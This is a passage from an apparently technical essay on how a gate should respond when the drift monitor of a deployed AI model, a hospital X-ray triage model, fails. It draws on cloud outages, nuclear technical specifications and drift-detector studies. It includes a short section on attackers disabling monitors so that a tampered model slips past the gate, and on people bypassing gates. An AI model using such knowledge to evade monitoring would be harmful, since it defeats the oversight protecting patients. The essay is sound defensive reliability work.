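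Requests were blocked because they had to pass through software that had crashed; the report doesn't describe a deliberate choice to fail closed. When a quota check stops working, blocking requests causes an outage across Google's cloud, which is worse than letting some customers exceed their allotment for an hour. Google's promise to fail open is therefore easy to defend for quota checks, but it would be dangerous for permission checks, where failing open could give strangers access to private data.

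According to BTW Media's *One policy, every region*, Google found that the primary failure in the outage had not directly affected existing streaming and infrastructure resources, so much of what was already running could carry on. If a gate requires a running model to get a new approval every hour, the model loses this protection unless a missing approval leads to something milder than a stop.

### Cloudflare, November 2025

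Cloudflare's outage on 18 November is closer to the failure of a drift monitor, because the component that failed was part of a machine-learning model. The model scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot, and customers use the scores to decide whom to block. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the model relies on a file listing the traits it uses to score requests, which the company rebuilds every five minutes. The file normally held about 60 traits, but a change to database permissions filled it with duplicates and pushed it past 200, the limit of the software that read it.

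Cloudflare was running two versions of its traffic software, and they failed differently. The new version crashed and returned error pages. The old one kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so customers whose rules blocked bots turned away many genuine visitors. Customers who didn't use the scores noticed nothing.

The old version made the mistake that Song warns against, by turning a missing value into a number. Whether a system fails "open" or "closed" can also depend on how later programs use that number. The same zero caused one website to admit visitors and another to block them. If the hospital's gate replaced a missing drift result with a zero, the effect would depend on whether the next program treated zero as "no drift" or as "no confidence".

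Engineers restored an earlier copy of the file, and most traffic flowed normally by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors. Cloudflare concluded in its December 2025 plan that when the bot model failed, it should have let requests through with a passable classification instead of dropping traffic by default. After the second outage, Cloudflare also wrote of replacing "incorrectly applied hard-fail logic" and expected some services to let customers choose between failing open and failing closed. That choice makes sense where customers bear the loss, since a bank and a recipe site may want to treat unscored visitors differently.

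By May 2026 Cloudflare had added a step to its policy. *Code Orange* describes a preference for "fail stale", which means continuing with the last configuration that worked. A service fails open or closed only if that isn't possible, and the choice depends on whether reduced service is better than none.

When the new version of the model is in doubt, a version that worked last month is a good fallback because it may well still work today. The hospital can't fall back on yesterday's drift result in the same way, because that result contains no information about today's images, and reusing it would mean reporting a stale result as normal.

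### How far the outages count against failing closed

Both companies decided that checks on live traffic should fail open more often, but they became stricter about changes. Google promised to spread data gradually, with time to detect problems, and to keep new features in critical software switched off by default. Cloudflare already released software in stages, first to its employees and then to growing shares of customers, but had let configuration changes skip those stages. It now sends them through the same process and automatically reverses them if something goes wrong. The outages are therefore evidence against blocking a running service by default, and if anything support strict gates for new releases.

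Even for running services, two outages are a biased sample, because a gate that fails closed produces error pages, headlines and a public report, while one that fails open may let through harm that nobody traces back to it. Outages also hurt the companies themselves badly, whereas much of the harm from unchecked requests may fall on others.

Failing open can also cause problems later. On 18 July 2025, a device that controlled part of Google's network lost its connection, according to the report copied in Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident*. The network failed open as intended, and at 07:39 engineers saw no effect on customers. When the network's layout changed at 07:50, it was still in its fail-open state, so it sent traffic along poor routes, which caused congestion and lost data. Similarly, a model without a monitor may do well while its inputs stay the same, but the monitor was there to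 detect when they changed.

### Too many flags for the reviewers

The simulations by Zeloni and colleagues give a rough idea of how much review work flags create. When new versions were exactly as good as the old one, the stricter setting still blocked or flagged 24% to 49% of them. The more lenient setting, which called for review at 50% instead of 40%, reduced this to between 17% and 39%, but it also released more of the versions that had become worse (30% to 44% of them). These figures concern small test sets, not broken monitors, so they indicate the size of the trade-off rather than the workload a hospital should expect.

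Monitors can fail in groups, which makes the problem worse. Suppose the hospital runs eight models with the costs above, and a network change disables all eight monitors and raises q to 10% for each model. The hospital has one reviewer, who can check four models properly. If she divides her time among all eight and catches half as much in each, r falls to 0.4. Flagging then costs 12.25 per model, or 98 in total. Flagging four and blocking four costs 58. The hospital should decide in advance which models the reviewer will check, because flagging a model without reviewing it properly amounts to permitting it.

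An AI judge could take over some of the review, but only after it has been tested. Zeloni and colleagues gave two judges the same 1,200 answers and asked them to detect those that the source documents didn't support. The cheaper judge had an AUC of 0.60, not much better than chance, yet its output was always in the right format and its explanations were plausible. The better judge had an AUC of 0.78 overall, ranging from 0.62 on legal contracts to 0.88 on its best subject. Someone who assumed r = 0.8 because a judge's reports looked professional could be badly wrong.

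### Bypasses

People under pressure may find a way around a strict gate. If they quietly bypass half of all blocks, then at q = 10% the average loss from blocking the running model rises from 10 to 15, because half the time the model runs with no review. Flagging, at 4.5, then looks even better compared with blocking.

The two outages show that even well-run organisations need a way past a gate, though they don't show staff evading one. Google recovered by switching off the failing check, using a control its engineers had built along with the new code. Cloudflare reduced the damage at 13:05, before it had found the cause, by routing two services around the new traffic software. The services fell back to an older version, where the same fault did less damage.

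Cloudflare also found that its own security controls had kept staff from the tools they needed. Customers had trouble logging in to the control panel too, because login required a Cloudflare service that was down. The company has since built backup access routes for 18 key services, and on 7 April 2026 it rehearsed emergency procedures with more than 200 people.

A hospital that wants its gate to stay in use should provide an official bypass. The bypass should require a named person and a reason, leave a record, and work when the usual login doesn't. Using it should flag the deployment rather than simply permit it, so that the review still takes place.

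### Deliberate outages

An attacker who knows what the gate does when the monitor fails can exploit it by disabling the monitor, which may well be easier to reach than the model. If the gate fails open, a model that someone has tampered with can then pass through it. If the gate fails closed, the attacker can take the model out of service and do so again the next night.

The hospital can't count on recognising an attack in time. Cloudflare's engineers first suspected a very large attack when an accidental fault caused an outage. The service kept recovering and failing again because the database alternated between producing good and bad files. Then the company's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, also happened to go down.

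Since the cause may be unclear for hours, the default should offer little reward to an attacker who wants to stop the model or misuse it. Flagging does this fairly well, because the model keeps ranking and a radiologist checks its results. An unexplained silence also calls for the higher estimate of q, because an attacker who has altered the model has good reason to silence the monitor at the same time. If there are signs that someone has tampered with the model itself, q may well exceed 23.75%, and blocking then has the lowest expected loss, even for a model in service.

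## How long a model may run without its monitor

When the hospital permits or flags a model whose monitor has failed, it relies on an estimate of q, the probability that the model is faulty at that moment. This estimate goes out of date because a model that was sound on Monday may begin to drift on Tuesday, and without a monitor the drift may still be unnoticed on Friday. Any decision to keep the model running therefore needs a time limit. This limit, called the allowed unmonitored time, is the longest period a model may run without a working monitor before a set action follows.

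### Why harm grows with the square of the time

Suppose harmful drift starts at a rate of λ per day and costs L per day until someone finds it. If the monitor is out for T days and λT is small, drift starts during the outage with a probability of about λT. On average it starts halfway through, so it lasts T/2 days. The expected harm is

λT × L × T/2 = λLT²/2.

Doubling the outage doubles the chance that drift starts and also doubles the time it lasts, so it quadruples the harm.

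For the hospital's running model, L is 200, as before. Let λ be 0.001, or about one harmful drift every 1,000 days. The expected harm is then 0.1 × T². The hospital must also set a harm budget, the expected harm it will accept from one outage before somebody has to decide again. With a budget of 2, T is √20, or about 4.5 days.

A compensating measure is a temporary check or restriction that replaces part of what the monitor did. If a radiologist skims the images that the model ranked low and prevents 80% of the harm, the expected harm falls to 0.02 × T² and the limit rises to 10 days. That is only slightly more than double the limit without this check, because expected harm grows with the square of the outage's length.

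### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the model was sound when the monitor failed. If there is a probability q that it was already faulty, this adds an expected harm of qL a day from the start, and the total is about qLT + λLT²/2. The table shows how long the budget of 2 lasts.

| Chance that the model was already faulty | Limit without review | Limit with review that prevents 80% of the harm |
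|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.5 days | 10 days |
| 0.1% | 3.6 days | 9 days |
| 10% | 2.4 hours | 12 hours |

The last row covers the case where one change may have broken both the monitor and the model. The hospital can then run the model without its monitor for only hours, so its engineers should find out why the monitor failed before they start to repair it.

The formula also assumes that a fault does its full harm from the first day. If the loss instead rises by 20 a day and reaches 200 after ten days, the limit without review is 8.4 days. Since the hospital can't know in advance whether drift will be sudden or gradual, it should plan for sudden drift. Only the faults that a working monitor would catch should count toward λ. This excludes the new infection with its faint haze, which does the same harm whether the monitor works or not.

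The least certain input is λ, the rate of harmful drift. The limit is proportional to 1/√λ, so a rate ten times higher shortens it from 4.5 days to 1.4, and a rate ten times lower extends it to 14. A single hospital has little evidence for any of these rates. Even if its model has run for 500 days without harmful drift, the rate could be 0.006 per day, because a model with that rate would run that long without harmful drift about 5% of the time. At that rate, the limit is only 1.8 days.

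Being unsure about λ also shortens the limit. Suppose the staff think that 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 are equally likely. Expected harm is proportional to λ, so they should use the average, 0.0037, not the middle value. This shortens the limit from 4.5 days to 2.3. A hospital that rents its model may need to use an even higher λ, since the supplier can change the model without notice.

### Time limits in nuclear plants

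US nuclear plants have worked under limits of this kind for decades. eCFR's *Technical specifications*, a federal rule dating from 1968, requires each licence to state the lowest equipment performance needed for safe operation. When equipment falls below that level, the operator must shut the reactor down or follow a remedy that the licence permits. Besides pumps, the rule covers monitors, including the instruments that warn the control room of serious deterioration in the pipes and vessel that hold the cooling water.

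The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes model wording for these licences. NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* (2021) for Westinghouse reactors require two working "trains" of emergency cooling equipment, each able to do the job alone. NRC's entry for a failure reads, in slightly simplified form:

| Condition | Required action | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| One or more trains inoperable | "Restore train(s) to OPERABLE status" | 72 hours |
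| Train not restored in time | Hot standby, then hot shutdown | 6 hours, then 12 hours, both from the missed deadline |
| Less cooling flow than one full train provides | General shutdown rule | Immediately |

Under the general shutdown rule, the operator has one hour to begin shutting down the reactor. The reactor must reach hot standby within 7 hours, hot shutdown within 13 and cold shutdown within 37.

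The 72 hours apply only while the plant still has the cooling flow of one full train. In a letter to operators, NRC explained that it wrote the standard specifications to preserve the "single failure criterion", which requires a plant's safety systems to still work after any one component fails. The operator therefore gets three days if only the spare is lost, but almost no time if the plant can no longer perform the function. The hospital has one monitor, so losing it resembles the last row of the table more than the first. The hospital can still justify allowing days instead of hours because harmful drift is rare and radiologists still read every image.

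Another entry in the same document sets a series of deadlines. If one control rod, which regulates the reactor's power, is out of position, the operator has to take these steps:

- Within one hour, confirm that the reactor can still be shut down with enough margin, or begin to restore the margin.
- Within two hours, reduce power to 75% or less.
- Every 12 hours, check the margin again.
- Within 72 hours, carry out three further checks.
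- Within five days, re-evaluate the safety analyses and confirm that they still hold for continued operation in this state.

An operator who misses any of these deadlines has six hours to bring the reactor to hot standby. The entry combines lower output, more checking and a new review of the safety argument. An organisation can apply all three to an AI model.

The calculation behind nuclear limits transfers less well. The NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2021) is the current guide for plants that want to change a limit. An earlier edition defined the added risk of an outage as the increase in the rate of core damage while the equipment is out, multiplied by the length of the outage. Under this formula, doubling the outage only doubles the added risk. Operators would soon notice core damage, but drift may keep doing harm for as long as nobody looks for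 it. A hospital that copied the formula would therefore underestimate the harm of long outages.

Nuclear time limits also usually start when a senior operator determines that the condition is not met, rather than when the equipment broke. This works if people notice failures quickly, but a drift monitor can fail silently. If the hospital discovers that its monitor has been reading the wrong server for five days, the 4.5-day limit has already passed. The hospital should start counting from the time of the newest image used for the last valid result.

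The earlier guide sensibly recommends standard limits, such as 8, 12, 24 or 72 hours and 7 or 14 days, because they simplify scheduling and auditing. The hospital could round its limits down to three days without review and seven with it. The expected harm would then be 0.9 and 0.98 respectively, and would stay within the budget even if λ were twice the estimate. With the average λ of 0.0037, the same rounding would give limits of one day and three days.

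### Repair intervals in aviation

Aviation uses a simpler scheme. An airline's minimum equipment list names the items that may be out of order when an aircraft departs, often on condition that the crew or mechanics take extra precautions. Each item has a repair category, which sets the deadline for fixing it. Category B usually allows three calendar days, category C ten and category D 120, not counting the day the crew recorded the fault. For category A, the list states a separate interval for each item.

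An organisation with many models could use similar categories instead of estimating λ separately for each. But the comparison with aircraft is imperfect, because two X-ray models from the same supplier may drift at very different rates if their hospitals have different scanners and patients. Aircraft of one type have similar parts and a long shared record of failures, which lets regulators judge which items an aircraft can fly without.

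### Compensating measures and fallbacks

NRC's earlier guide lists backup equipment, more frequent checks, and better procedures and training as ways to offset added risk. It also warns against relying too heavily on such measures, for example by assuming optimistically that people will carry them out reliably. The hospital's extension to 10 days depends on this kind of assumption, because it counts on the radiologist to prevent 80% of the harm. If the radiologist prevents only 50%, the limit is 6.3 days, and a 10-day outage has an expected harm of 5, which is two and a half times the budget.

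Checking a sample of the low-ranked images takes less time than skimming all of them, but it protects fewer patients. Suppose that, because of a fault, 5% of the low-ranked images show emergencies. A random sample of 60 would contain at least one of them 95% of the time, so a daily sample would probably reveal the fault and limit how long the drift lasts. But patients outside the sample would still wait until someone acted on the finding, whereas a full skim would protect them from the first day.

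Other instruments can do part of the monitor's work if people know when to check them. A plant document in the NRC's files describes leak detectors that set off an alarm in the control room when they fail. The alarm prompts operators to check the other sensors, which use different methods. In the hospital, a message that the monitor is down could include the number of X-rays from each scanner and the share that the model ranked as urgent, if another system records these figures.

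When compensating measures are not enough, a fallback has to replace the model. Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, recommend defining this fallback before deployment, because people who improvise during a failure tend to act inconsistently and leave no record. They draw on three health apps they helped run. One, Oralytics, decides twice a day whether to prompt someone about brushing their teeth. If its algorithm could not retrieve the data it needed, the app chose among the available options with equal probability. Users still received a decision, and the trial's data remained complete.

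A random choice is acceptable for toothbrushing prompts because a wrong one does little harm. For X-rays, a random order would be no better than order of arrival. The example is useful because the app's developers had chosen the fallback in advance and the app could carry it out without the missing data.

UK regulators require financial firms to set an "impact tolerance", the maximum disruption they can accept, for each important service, and to show that they can stay within it in severe but plausible scenarios. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that a limit on downtime is not enough for AI because a model can drift without going down. He proposes that firms also decide in advance how inaccurate a model may become before they treat it as failed and switch to the fallback. The proposal is sensible, but a firm can apply it only if it can measure accuracy, which is harder when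 the monitor is down, so the firm also needs a time limit.

Shelby also argues that a documented fallback "is not a control" unless the firm has resourced it. If the fallback relies on people, there must be enough of them, and they must practise and still know how to do the work without the model. In one of his examples, a payments firm replaced its rule-based transaction checks with a model and then dismantled the rules, so it has nothing to switch back to, even if its risk register lists a fallback. Shelby's examples are illustrations and he did not test the framework in a firm, but the hospital can easily check its own fallback by reading in order of arrival for one planned shift and measuring how long emergencies wait. If it has cut night staff since it introduced the model, the fallback may be slower than it used to be, and D, the daily cost of blocking, may be higher than 10.

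### A sequence of steps

The hospital could combine these measures in sequence, starting with the one that needs the fewest resources. The times run from the last valid monitor result and apply to an ordinary monitor failure.

| Latest time | Step | What the hospital does |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as the gate detects the failure | Freeze releases | Holds new versions and wider rollouts, and postpones changes to scanners or image formats |
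| 24 hours | Add checks by people | Has a radiologist skim the low-ranked images |
| 3 days | Restrict the model | Lets no X-ray wait more than an hour longer than it would in order of arrival |
| 7 days | Switch to the fallback | Returns to the old version if its monitor works, or asks a named person to decide |
| 30 days | Stop | Reads all X-rays in order of arrival |

The freeze comes first because it has little downside and keeps λ from rising. The NRC has a similar rule for reactors. While required equipment is out of service, an operator generally can't move the reactor into a state that needs it, unless the specifications allow the reactor to stay in that state indefinitely without it, a risk assessment supports the move, or the entry for that equipment makes an exception.

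Human checks should start early. At 80% prevention, starting them one day late lowers the limit only from 10 days to 9.8, but starting four days late lowers it to 6, because the outage has already used 1.6 of the budget of 2 by then.

Restricting a model often means cutting its traffic, but this can do more harm than good. If the hospital read half its X-rays in order of arrival from day three to day seven, it would lose a benefit of 5 a day, or 20 in total, and prevent an expected harm of only about 0.4. A limit on waiting times protects the same patients and loses much less of the benefit. For an agent that writes and sends email, the best restriction is probably to remove its permission to send, so that a person has to approve each draft.

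Returning to the old version helps only if the monitor still works for that version. A new scanner can make both versions drift, and if the monitor is down for both, the hospital will be running the old version unmonitored too.

The harm budget and the expected-cost rule give conflicting answers on day seven, so a person needs to decide. With review, the expected loss that day is 0.5 for the radiologist's time plus about 0.3 for undetected harm, compared with 10 for stopping the model. Under the expected-cost rule alone, the hospital would continue for about 270 days, until q reached 23.75%. By then nobody should trust the original estimates of λ or of how much the review catches. The named person should therefore look at what the review has found, estimate the risk again, and either stop the model or extend the limit by up to a week. Where switching to the fallback causes little loss, as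 may be true for the email agent, the gate can stop the model automatically on day seven.

Nuclear regulation offers a precedent for the final limit of 30 days. Some plants are allowed to calculate a longer repair time from their current risk, up to a maximum of 30 days, and they have to recalculate it when the state of the plant changes. The hospital should likewise recalculate if something changes during the outage, such as an urgent scanner replacement. If a shared cause becomes likely, the first four steps have to fit into 12 hours.

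### Examining the unobserved period

A repaired monitor must pass a test before the gate accepts its results. The NRC allows operators to return equipment to service under special controls solely to test whether it works. The hospital can do the same by running the monitor on altered and unaltered X-rays while the gate still records it as failed. If the model has been stopped, the hospital can run it in shadow mode to give the monitor live outputs to test.

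The first normal result on live images is weak evidence that the model is working properly. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when the number of urgent rankings among 200 images is at least three standard deviations above normal. If a fault has raised the share of urgent rankings from 10% to 16%, a single test misses it about 55% of the time. Tests on five batches, which take ten hours in full service, would all miss it only about 5% of the time if the batches are independent.

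Even five normal batches can't reveal drift that began and ended during the outage, so the hospital should run the stored images and scores from the outage through the repaired monitor. Seven days contain 16,800 X-rays, or 84 batches of 200. With that many batches, a sound model would probably trigger at least one false alarm in about a fifth of such weeks. The hospital should therefore look at the images behind a single alarm and suspect drift if there is a run of them.

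By then radiologists have also read most of the images. The hospital can list every emergency that the model ranked low and check how long each patient waited. This is a better test than the monitor's, because it compares the model's rankings with correct answers and could reveal concept drift. It may also identify patients who need follow-up.

None of this is possible unless the hospital has kept the right records. In one deployment of HeartSteps, an app that encourages physical activity, recent step counts arrived too late for the algorithm to use, so it used estimates. The system did not log the estimates, and the real counts later overwrote them. Ghosh and colleagues report that researchers could no longer reconstruct why the algorithm had made its decisions. The hospital should store each image as the model received it, with the score, the time and the model version, and should never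 replace it with a corrected copy. If engineers repair the model during the freeze, they should give it a new version number so that reviewers can tell which version ranked which patient.

The review should also record why the monitor failed. If a reactor's automatic safety system does not work as it should, federal rules require the operator to notify the NRC and record the cause and the reasoning behind the measures to prevent a repeat. If a reactor exceeds one of its safety limits, it can't restart until the NRC authorises it. The hospital could similarly let the model return to normal service after a clean review but require a named person's approval if the review finds drift.

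### Repeated outages

If every brief recovery resets the clock, a monitor can keep failing without the time limit ever expiring. NRC's standard specifications describe this problem for two safety functions. An operator could alternate between faults in one and faults in the other so that no single deadline expired, and run the plant indefinitely without meeting the full requirement. NRC therefore requires a limit on the total time the plant may run with any unbroken combination of such faults.

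For example, suppose two pumps have a seven-day repair limit. The first fails on day zero and the second on day five, and engineers repair the first within an hour of the second failure. They then have until day eight to repair the second pump, because the rules add 24 hours to the original seven days rather than starting a new seven-day period that would last until day 12.

The hospital's clock should keep running until the monitor has passed its tests, produced five normal batches and checked the images from the outage. If the monitor fails again before then, the hospital should count both failures as one outage. After a complete recovery the clock can reset, because the staff again have good evidence that the model is sound.

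A monitor that recovers fully after each outage can still fail too often. If it failed for three days at a time and recovered for only half a day in between, it would have 26 outages in 91 days. Each has an expected harm of 0.9 without review, so together they reach about 23, more than 11 times the budget for one outage. To prevent this, the hospital could allow a total of seven unmonitored days in any 90 before the named person has to decide again. Two three-day outages and a one-day outage would reach that limit, with a combined expected harm of 1.9 without review.

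## How reliable the monitor must be

With an allowance of seven unmonitored days in any 90, the monitor could be down almost 8% of the time. This low standard is enough only because the hospital's gate keeps the model running through short outages. If the gate stopped the model at every outage, the monitor would have to be about as dependable as the model itself. Even a monitor that runs every hour may miss drift, or raise so many false alarms that nobody looks at them.

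### Downtime

Availability is the share of time that a system is working. A monitor with 99.5% availability is down for 0.5% of the 720 hours in a 30-day month, or 3.6 hours. Suppose the model alone is available 99.9% of the time, which means about 43 minutes of downtime a month. If the gate stops the model whenever the monitor is down, the service works only when both do. If they fail independently, the availability of the service is 0.999 × 0.995, or about 99.4%, and its downtime rises to about 4.3 hours a month. A team that has promised its users 99.9% availability can't keep that promise with this monitor and gate, even if the model itself never goes down.

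If each day without the model loses the hospital D = 10, stopping it for 3.6 hours a month loses 1.5. Letting it run unmonitored for the same hours has an expected loss of about 0.03 if the monitor's failures are unrelated to the model. In that case, a gate that fails closed would lose the hospital nearly 50 times as much as one that lets the model run, unless the hospital bought a much better monitor.

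An availability percentage also doesn't show how long each outage lasts. Availability of 99.5% allows about 44 hours of downtime a year. Because the expected harm from new drift grows with the square of an outage's length, a single 44-hour outage causes 12 times as much expected harm as 12 equal outages totalling 44 hours. The hospital should therefore set a maximum outage length as well as an availability target.

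Reported availability usually leaves out failures that nobody noticed. If the monitor reads the wrong server for five days once a year, that adds downtime equal to 1.4% of the year, nearly three times the reported downtime. Heartbeats and seeded drift help operators notice such failures sooner, so they may improve true availability more than software that crashes less often.

### Two monitors and shared causes

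A second monitor reduces downtime if either one is sufficient on its own. If each is down 0.5% of the time and their failures are independent, both are down 0.5% × 0.5% = 0.0025% of the time. Availability is then 99.9975%, or about a minute of downtime a month.

Two monitors tend to share a network, a login or a supplier, so one event can stop both. Suppose each monitor is down 0.5% of the time, and 10% of that downtime comes from shared causes. Shared events then stop both monitors 0.05% of the time, and separate failures overlap for another 0.002%. At least one monitor is available about 99.95% of the time, but both are down more than 20 times as often as they would be if all failures were independent.

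| Monitors | Share of downtime from common causes | Availability | Downtime a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | – | 99.5% | 3.6 hours |
| Two | None | 99.9975% | 1 minute |
| Two | 10% | 99.948% | 22.5 minutes |
| Three | 10% | 99.950% | 21.6 minutes |
| Two | 5% | 99.973% | 11.8 minutes |

A third copy of the monitor prevents less than a minute of downtime a month, because it helps only in the rare moments when the other two have failed for separate reasons. Halving the failures that hit every copy at once prevents nearly 11 minutes. In June 2025, for example, one policy with blank fields crashed the copies of Service Control that Google ran in every region.

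The hospital would gain more from its second monitor by running it on another server, with its own login and image feed, and by updating the two monitors on different days. Using different software for the second monitor would help further, since two copies of the same program have the same bugs.

### How many monitors must agree

With several monitors, the gate needs a rule for handling disagreements between them. Suppose each monitor has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each hourly test and an 80% chance of detecting a particular drift. The table assumes their errors and outages are independent.

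| Rule for an alarm | False alarms a month | Chance of detecting the drift | Share of time with enough monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 7.2 | 80% | 99.5% |
| Either of two | 14.3 | 96% | 99.9975% |
| Both of two | 0.07 | 64% | 99.0% |
| Two of three | 0.2 | 90% | 99.99% |

Accepting an alarm from either of two monitors catches more drift but doubles the false alarms. Requiring both to raise an alarm nearly eliminates false alarms, but it misses more than a third of the drift and stops working when either monitor is down. Requiring two of three improves on a single monitor in every column, so it is attractive if the hospital can afford three. If one of the three is down, however, both remaining monitors must raise an alarm, and detection drops to 64%. The gate could instead accept an alarm from either one until the third is back.

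The monitors' errors are even less likely to be independent than their crashes. All the monitors process the same X-rays, so an hour with unusually many elderly patients may cause each of them to report drift wrongly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) raises the same problem for groups of AI models that vote. The classical results in favour of voting assume independent errors, but language models often share training data and fail in similar ways. If three monitors always made the same mistakes, the two-of-three rule would perform the same as one monitor.

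The rule can also depend on the response. An alarm from either monitor could be enough to flag the model, because checking some images needlessly does little harm. Stopping the model needlessly does much more, so the hospital could require alarms from both monitors before stopping it automatically.

### A drift test step by step

A common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two sets of numbers without assuming that they follow any particular pattern. Suppose the hospital's reference holds 2,000 urgency scores and the monitor has collected 200 new ones. The test takes four steps:

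1. For every possible score, compute the share of reference images that score at or below it.
2. Compute the same shares for the new images.
3. Find the score at which the two shares differ most. The size of this gap is called D.
4. Raise an alarm if D is larger than chance alone would produce in 99% of tests when nothing has changed.

For samples of sizes n and m, the limit in the last step is about 1.63 × √((n + m)/(nm)), which is 0.12 here. If 70% of the reference images score 40 or less, but only 55% of the new ones do, and the gap is no wider at any other score, then D is 0.15 and the monitor raises an alarm. With only 100 new images, the limit would be 0.17 and the same gap would not raise an alarm.

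The test needs a number for each image, which can come from the model's score or from another program. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support*, which studied a model that checks the position of feeding tubes on chest X-rays, combined the test with a classifier that estimated the probability of drift. Without drift, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that a gap at least that large would occur by chance 41% of the time. With images from another manufacturer's equipment, the p-value fell below 0.001. The model's accuracy had also dropped, so the alarm was useful in this case.

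A test's false-alarm rate is the probability of an alarm when nothing has changed. The hospital can set this rate, and here it is 1%. The test's power is the probability of an alarm when a given drift has occurred, and it depends on the size and kind of drift, the number of images and the false-alarm rate.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can detect many kinds of change, but it has little power against some that matter. If the share of urgent rankings rises from 10% to 16% and the other scores stay the same, D is only about 0.06. The test would need about 1,200 images, or half a day of full service, for an even chance of an alarm. Counting the urgent rankings gives about the same chance with 200 images. A monitor should probably do both, since the count detects a known danger quickly and the general test may reveal a change nobody anticipated.

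### False alarms and missed drift

Hourly tests at the 1% level give about seven false alarms in a 720-hour month. If harmful drift starts once in 1,000 days, as assumed earlier for the hospital, its staff would deal with about 240 false alarms for every real drift, and might well have stopped checking alarms by the time it starts. Leest and colleagues list this alert fatigue among three critical challenges that practitioners report. They also note that tests comparing two samples raise too many alerts when people set the thresholds without knowledge of the field.

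Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also makes the monitor less likely to detect a real fault. Suppose the monitor counts how many of the latest 200 images were ranked urgent, and the expected count is 20 normally and 32 when there is a fault.

| Alarm when the count reaches | False-alarm rate | False alarms a month, with hourly tests | Power in a single test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 1.0% | 7 | 61% |
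| 33 | 0.3% | 2 | 45% |

The lower power is less serious because the monitor keeps testing. If it tests separate batches of 200, one every two hours, it detects the fault after 3.3 hours on average with a threshold of 31, and after 4.4 hours with a threshold of 33. Real faults are rare, and the higher threshold delays their detection by about an hour.

Requiring two alarms in a row has a larger effect. With separate batches and a threshold of 31, it cuts false alarms from 3.4 a month to about one every two and a half years, but raises the average delay from 3.3 hours to 8.7. At a loss of 200 a day, the extra delay adds 45 per fault, or about 1.4 a month. Responding to a single alarm is therefore worthwhile as long as each false alarm uses up less than 0.4, which is most of a day's skimming by a radiologist. A sensible compromise is to look at the images after one alarm and restrict the model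 after two in a row.

Testing small groups separately makes the choice harder. Leest and colleagues point out that failures often affect only part of the data and don't show up in overall figures, as when one of the hospital's scanners goes wrong. If the hospital has ten scanners and tests each one hourly at the 1% level, it can expect 72 false alarms a month, and each test uses only about ten images. Testing each scanner daily would use about 240 images per test and cause three false alarms a month, but it would take up to a day to reveal the fault.

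### Drift detectors on real data

These calculations assume well-behaved tests. Three studies measured what detectors do with real data, two of them with chest X-rays.

In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) compared five detectors on census records with 14 features, such as age and occupation. He simulated 30 days of monitoring with each of five random seeds, drawing each day's batch at random from the reference data so that there was no drift. The population stability index, which is popular in credit scoring, did worst by far. It sorts the data into bins (ten in this study) and adds up (p − q) × ln(p/q) across them, where p and q are the shares of the new and reference data that fall in each bin. A result of 0.2 or more raises an alarm.

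| Batch size | Days with a false alarm from the index, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 29 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 250 | 0.4 |

This result is plausible. In a batch of 50, chance alone gives each feature an average index of about 0.18, which is almost enough for an alarm. With 14 features, at least one will nearly always exceed the threshold. A hospital that used the index on 100 images an hour, with the usual threshold, could expect an alarm almost every hour.

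Singh's results for the other detectors are less reliable, because the experiment probably didn't run those tests as he describes them. A test at the 5% level should raise a false alarm on about 1.5 days in 30, even if it checks only one feature, but his tables show at most 0.4 for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. He also writes that a Bonferroni correction, which divides the false-alarm rate by the number of tests, reduced false alarms substantially, but his tables show the same counts with and without it.

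*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested drift detectors on 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Ontario. The X-rays included real drift caused by COVID-19, and the researchers created artificial drift by replacing part of a sample with images from one group of patients. The most sensitive detector combined image features with the model's outputs.

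With 500 images in each set, the detector never came close to an alarm, even when Kore and colleagues replaced half the sample with images of men. With 4,000 images, it raised an alarm once they had replaced 40%. The hospital in the example would need 40 hours to collect that many images. Sensitivity at this sample size also differed between age groups. The detector raised an alarm when they replaced 5% of the sample with patients aged 18 to 35, but they had to replace 30% when the patients were over 65. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference, and they warn that such a detector may protect some patients better than others.

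In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) found much higher sensitivity with far fewer images. They altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, for example by changing the brightness, adding noise or blurring, and compared 200 altered images with 200 reference images. One monitor used the representation, the numbers inside the model just before its final layer, and another used five of the model's outputs. Across two models, the representation monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. On unaltered images, each raised one or two false alarms in 30 tests.

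The two X-ray studies are compatible, because blurring affects every image while a change in the mix of patients affects only some, and often subtly. The sample size a monitor needs therefore depends on the kind of drift, so the hospital should test its own monitor against the changes it is most concerned about.

Badea and colleagues also tested whether an alarm indicates harm. They changed the representation in directions that the model's final layer ignores, so all 18 outputs stayed the same to within rounding error. The representation monitor raised an alarm in all six tests, and the output monitor raised none. The alarms correctly detected a change, but a gate that stopped the model in response would have prevented no harm.

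The researchers disclose that both of their original models fell short of the accuracy they had required in advance, and that they kept the models anyway. They repeated the experiment with two better models and got the same separation. In that second experiment they also deliberately shifted the outputs. The four larger shifts made the models' predictions worse, and the output monitor detected all of them while the representation monitor detected none.

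Neither monitor can therefore replace the other, so the hospital has good reason to run both instead of two copies of one. Two copies would reduce downtime but miss the same changes. If only the representation monitor raises an alarm, an engineer could check the scanners, and if the output monitor raises one, a radiologist could review the rankings.

### Monitors that are models

Some monitors are themselves AI models, which can drift too. In *MOSS*, Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026) describe one built at Target, the US retailer. Every four hours, a language model scores a sample of product recommendations from 1 to 10, and those with low scores go to human reviewers. The system had run for more than six months and revealed two confirmed defects, including one that recommended adult horror novels alongside a children's book.

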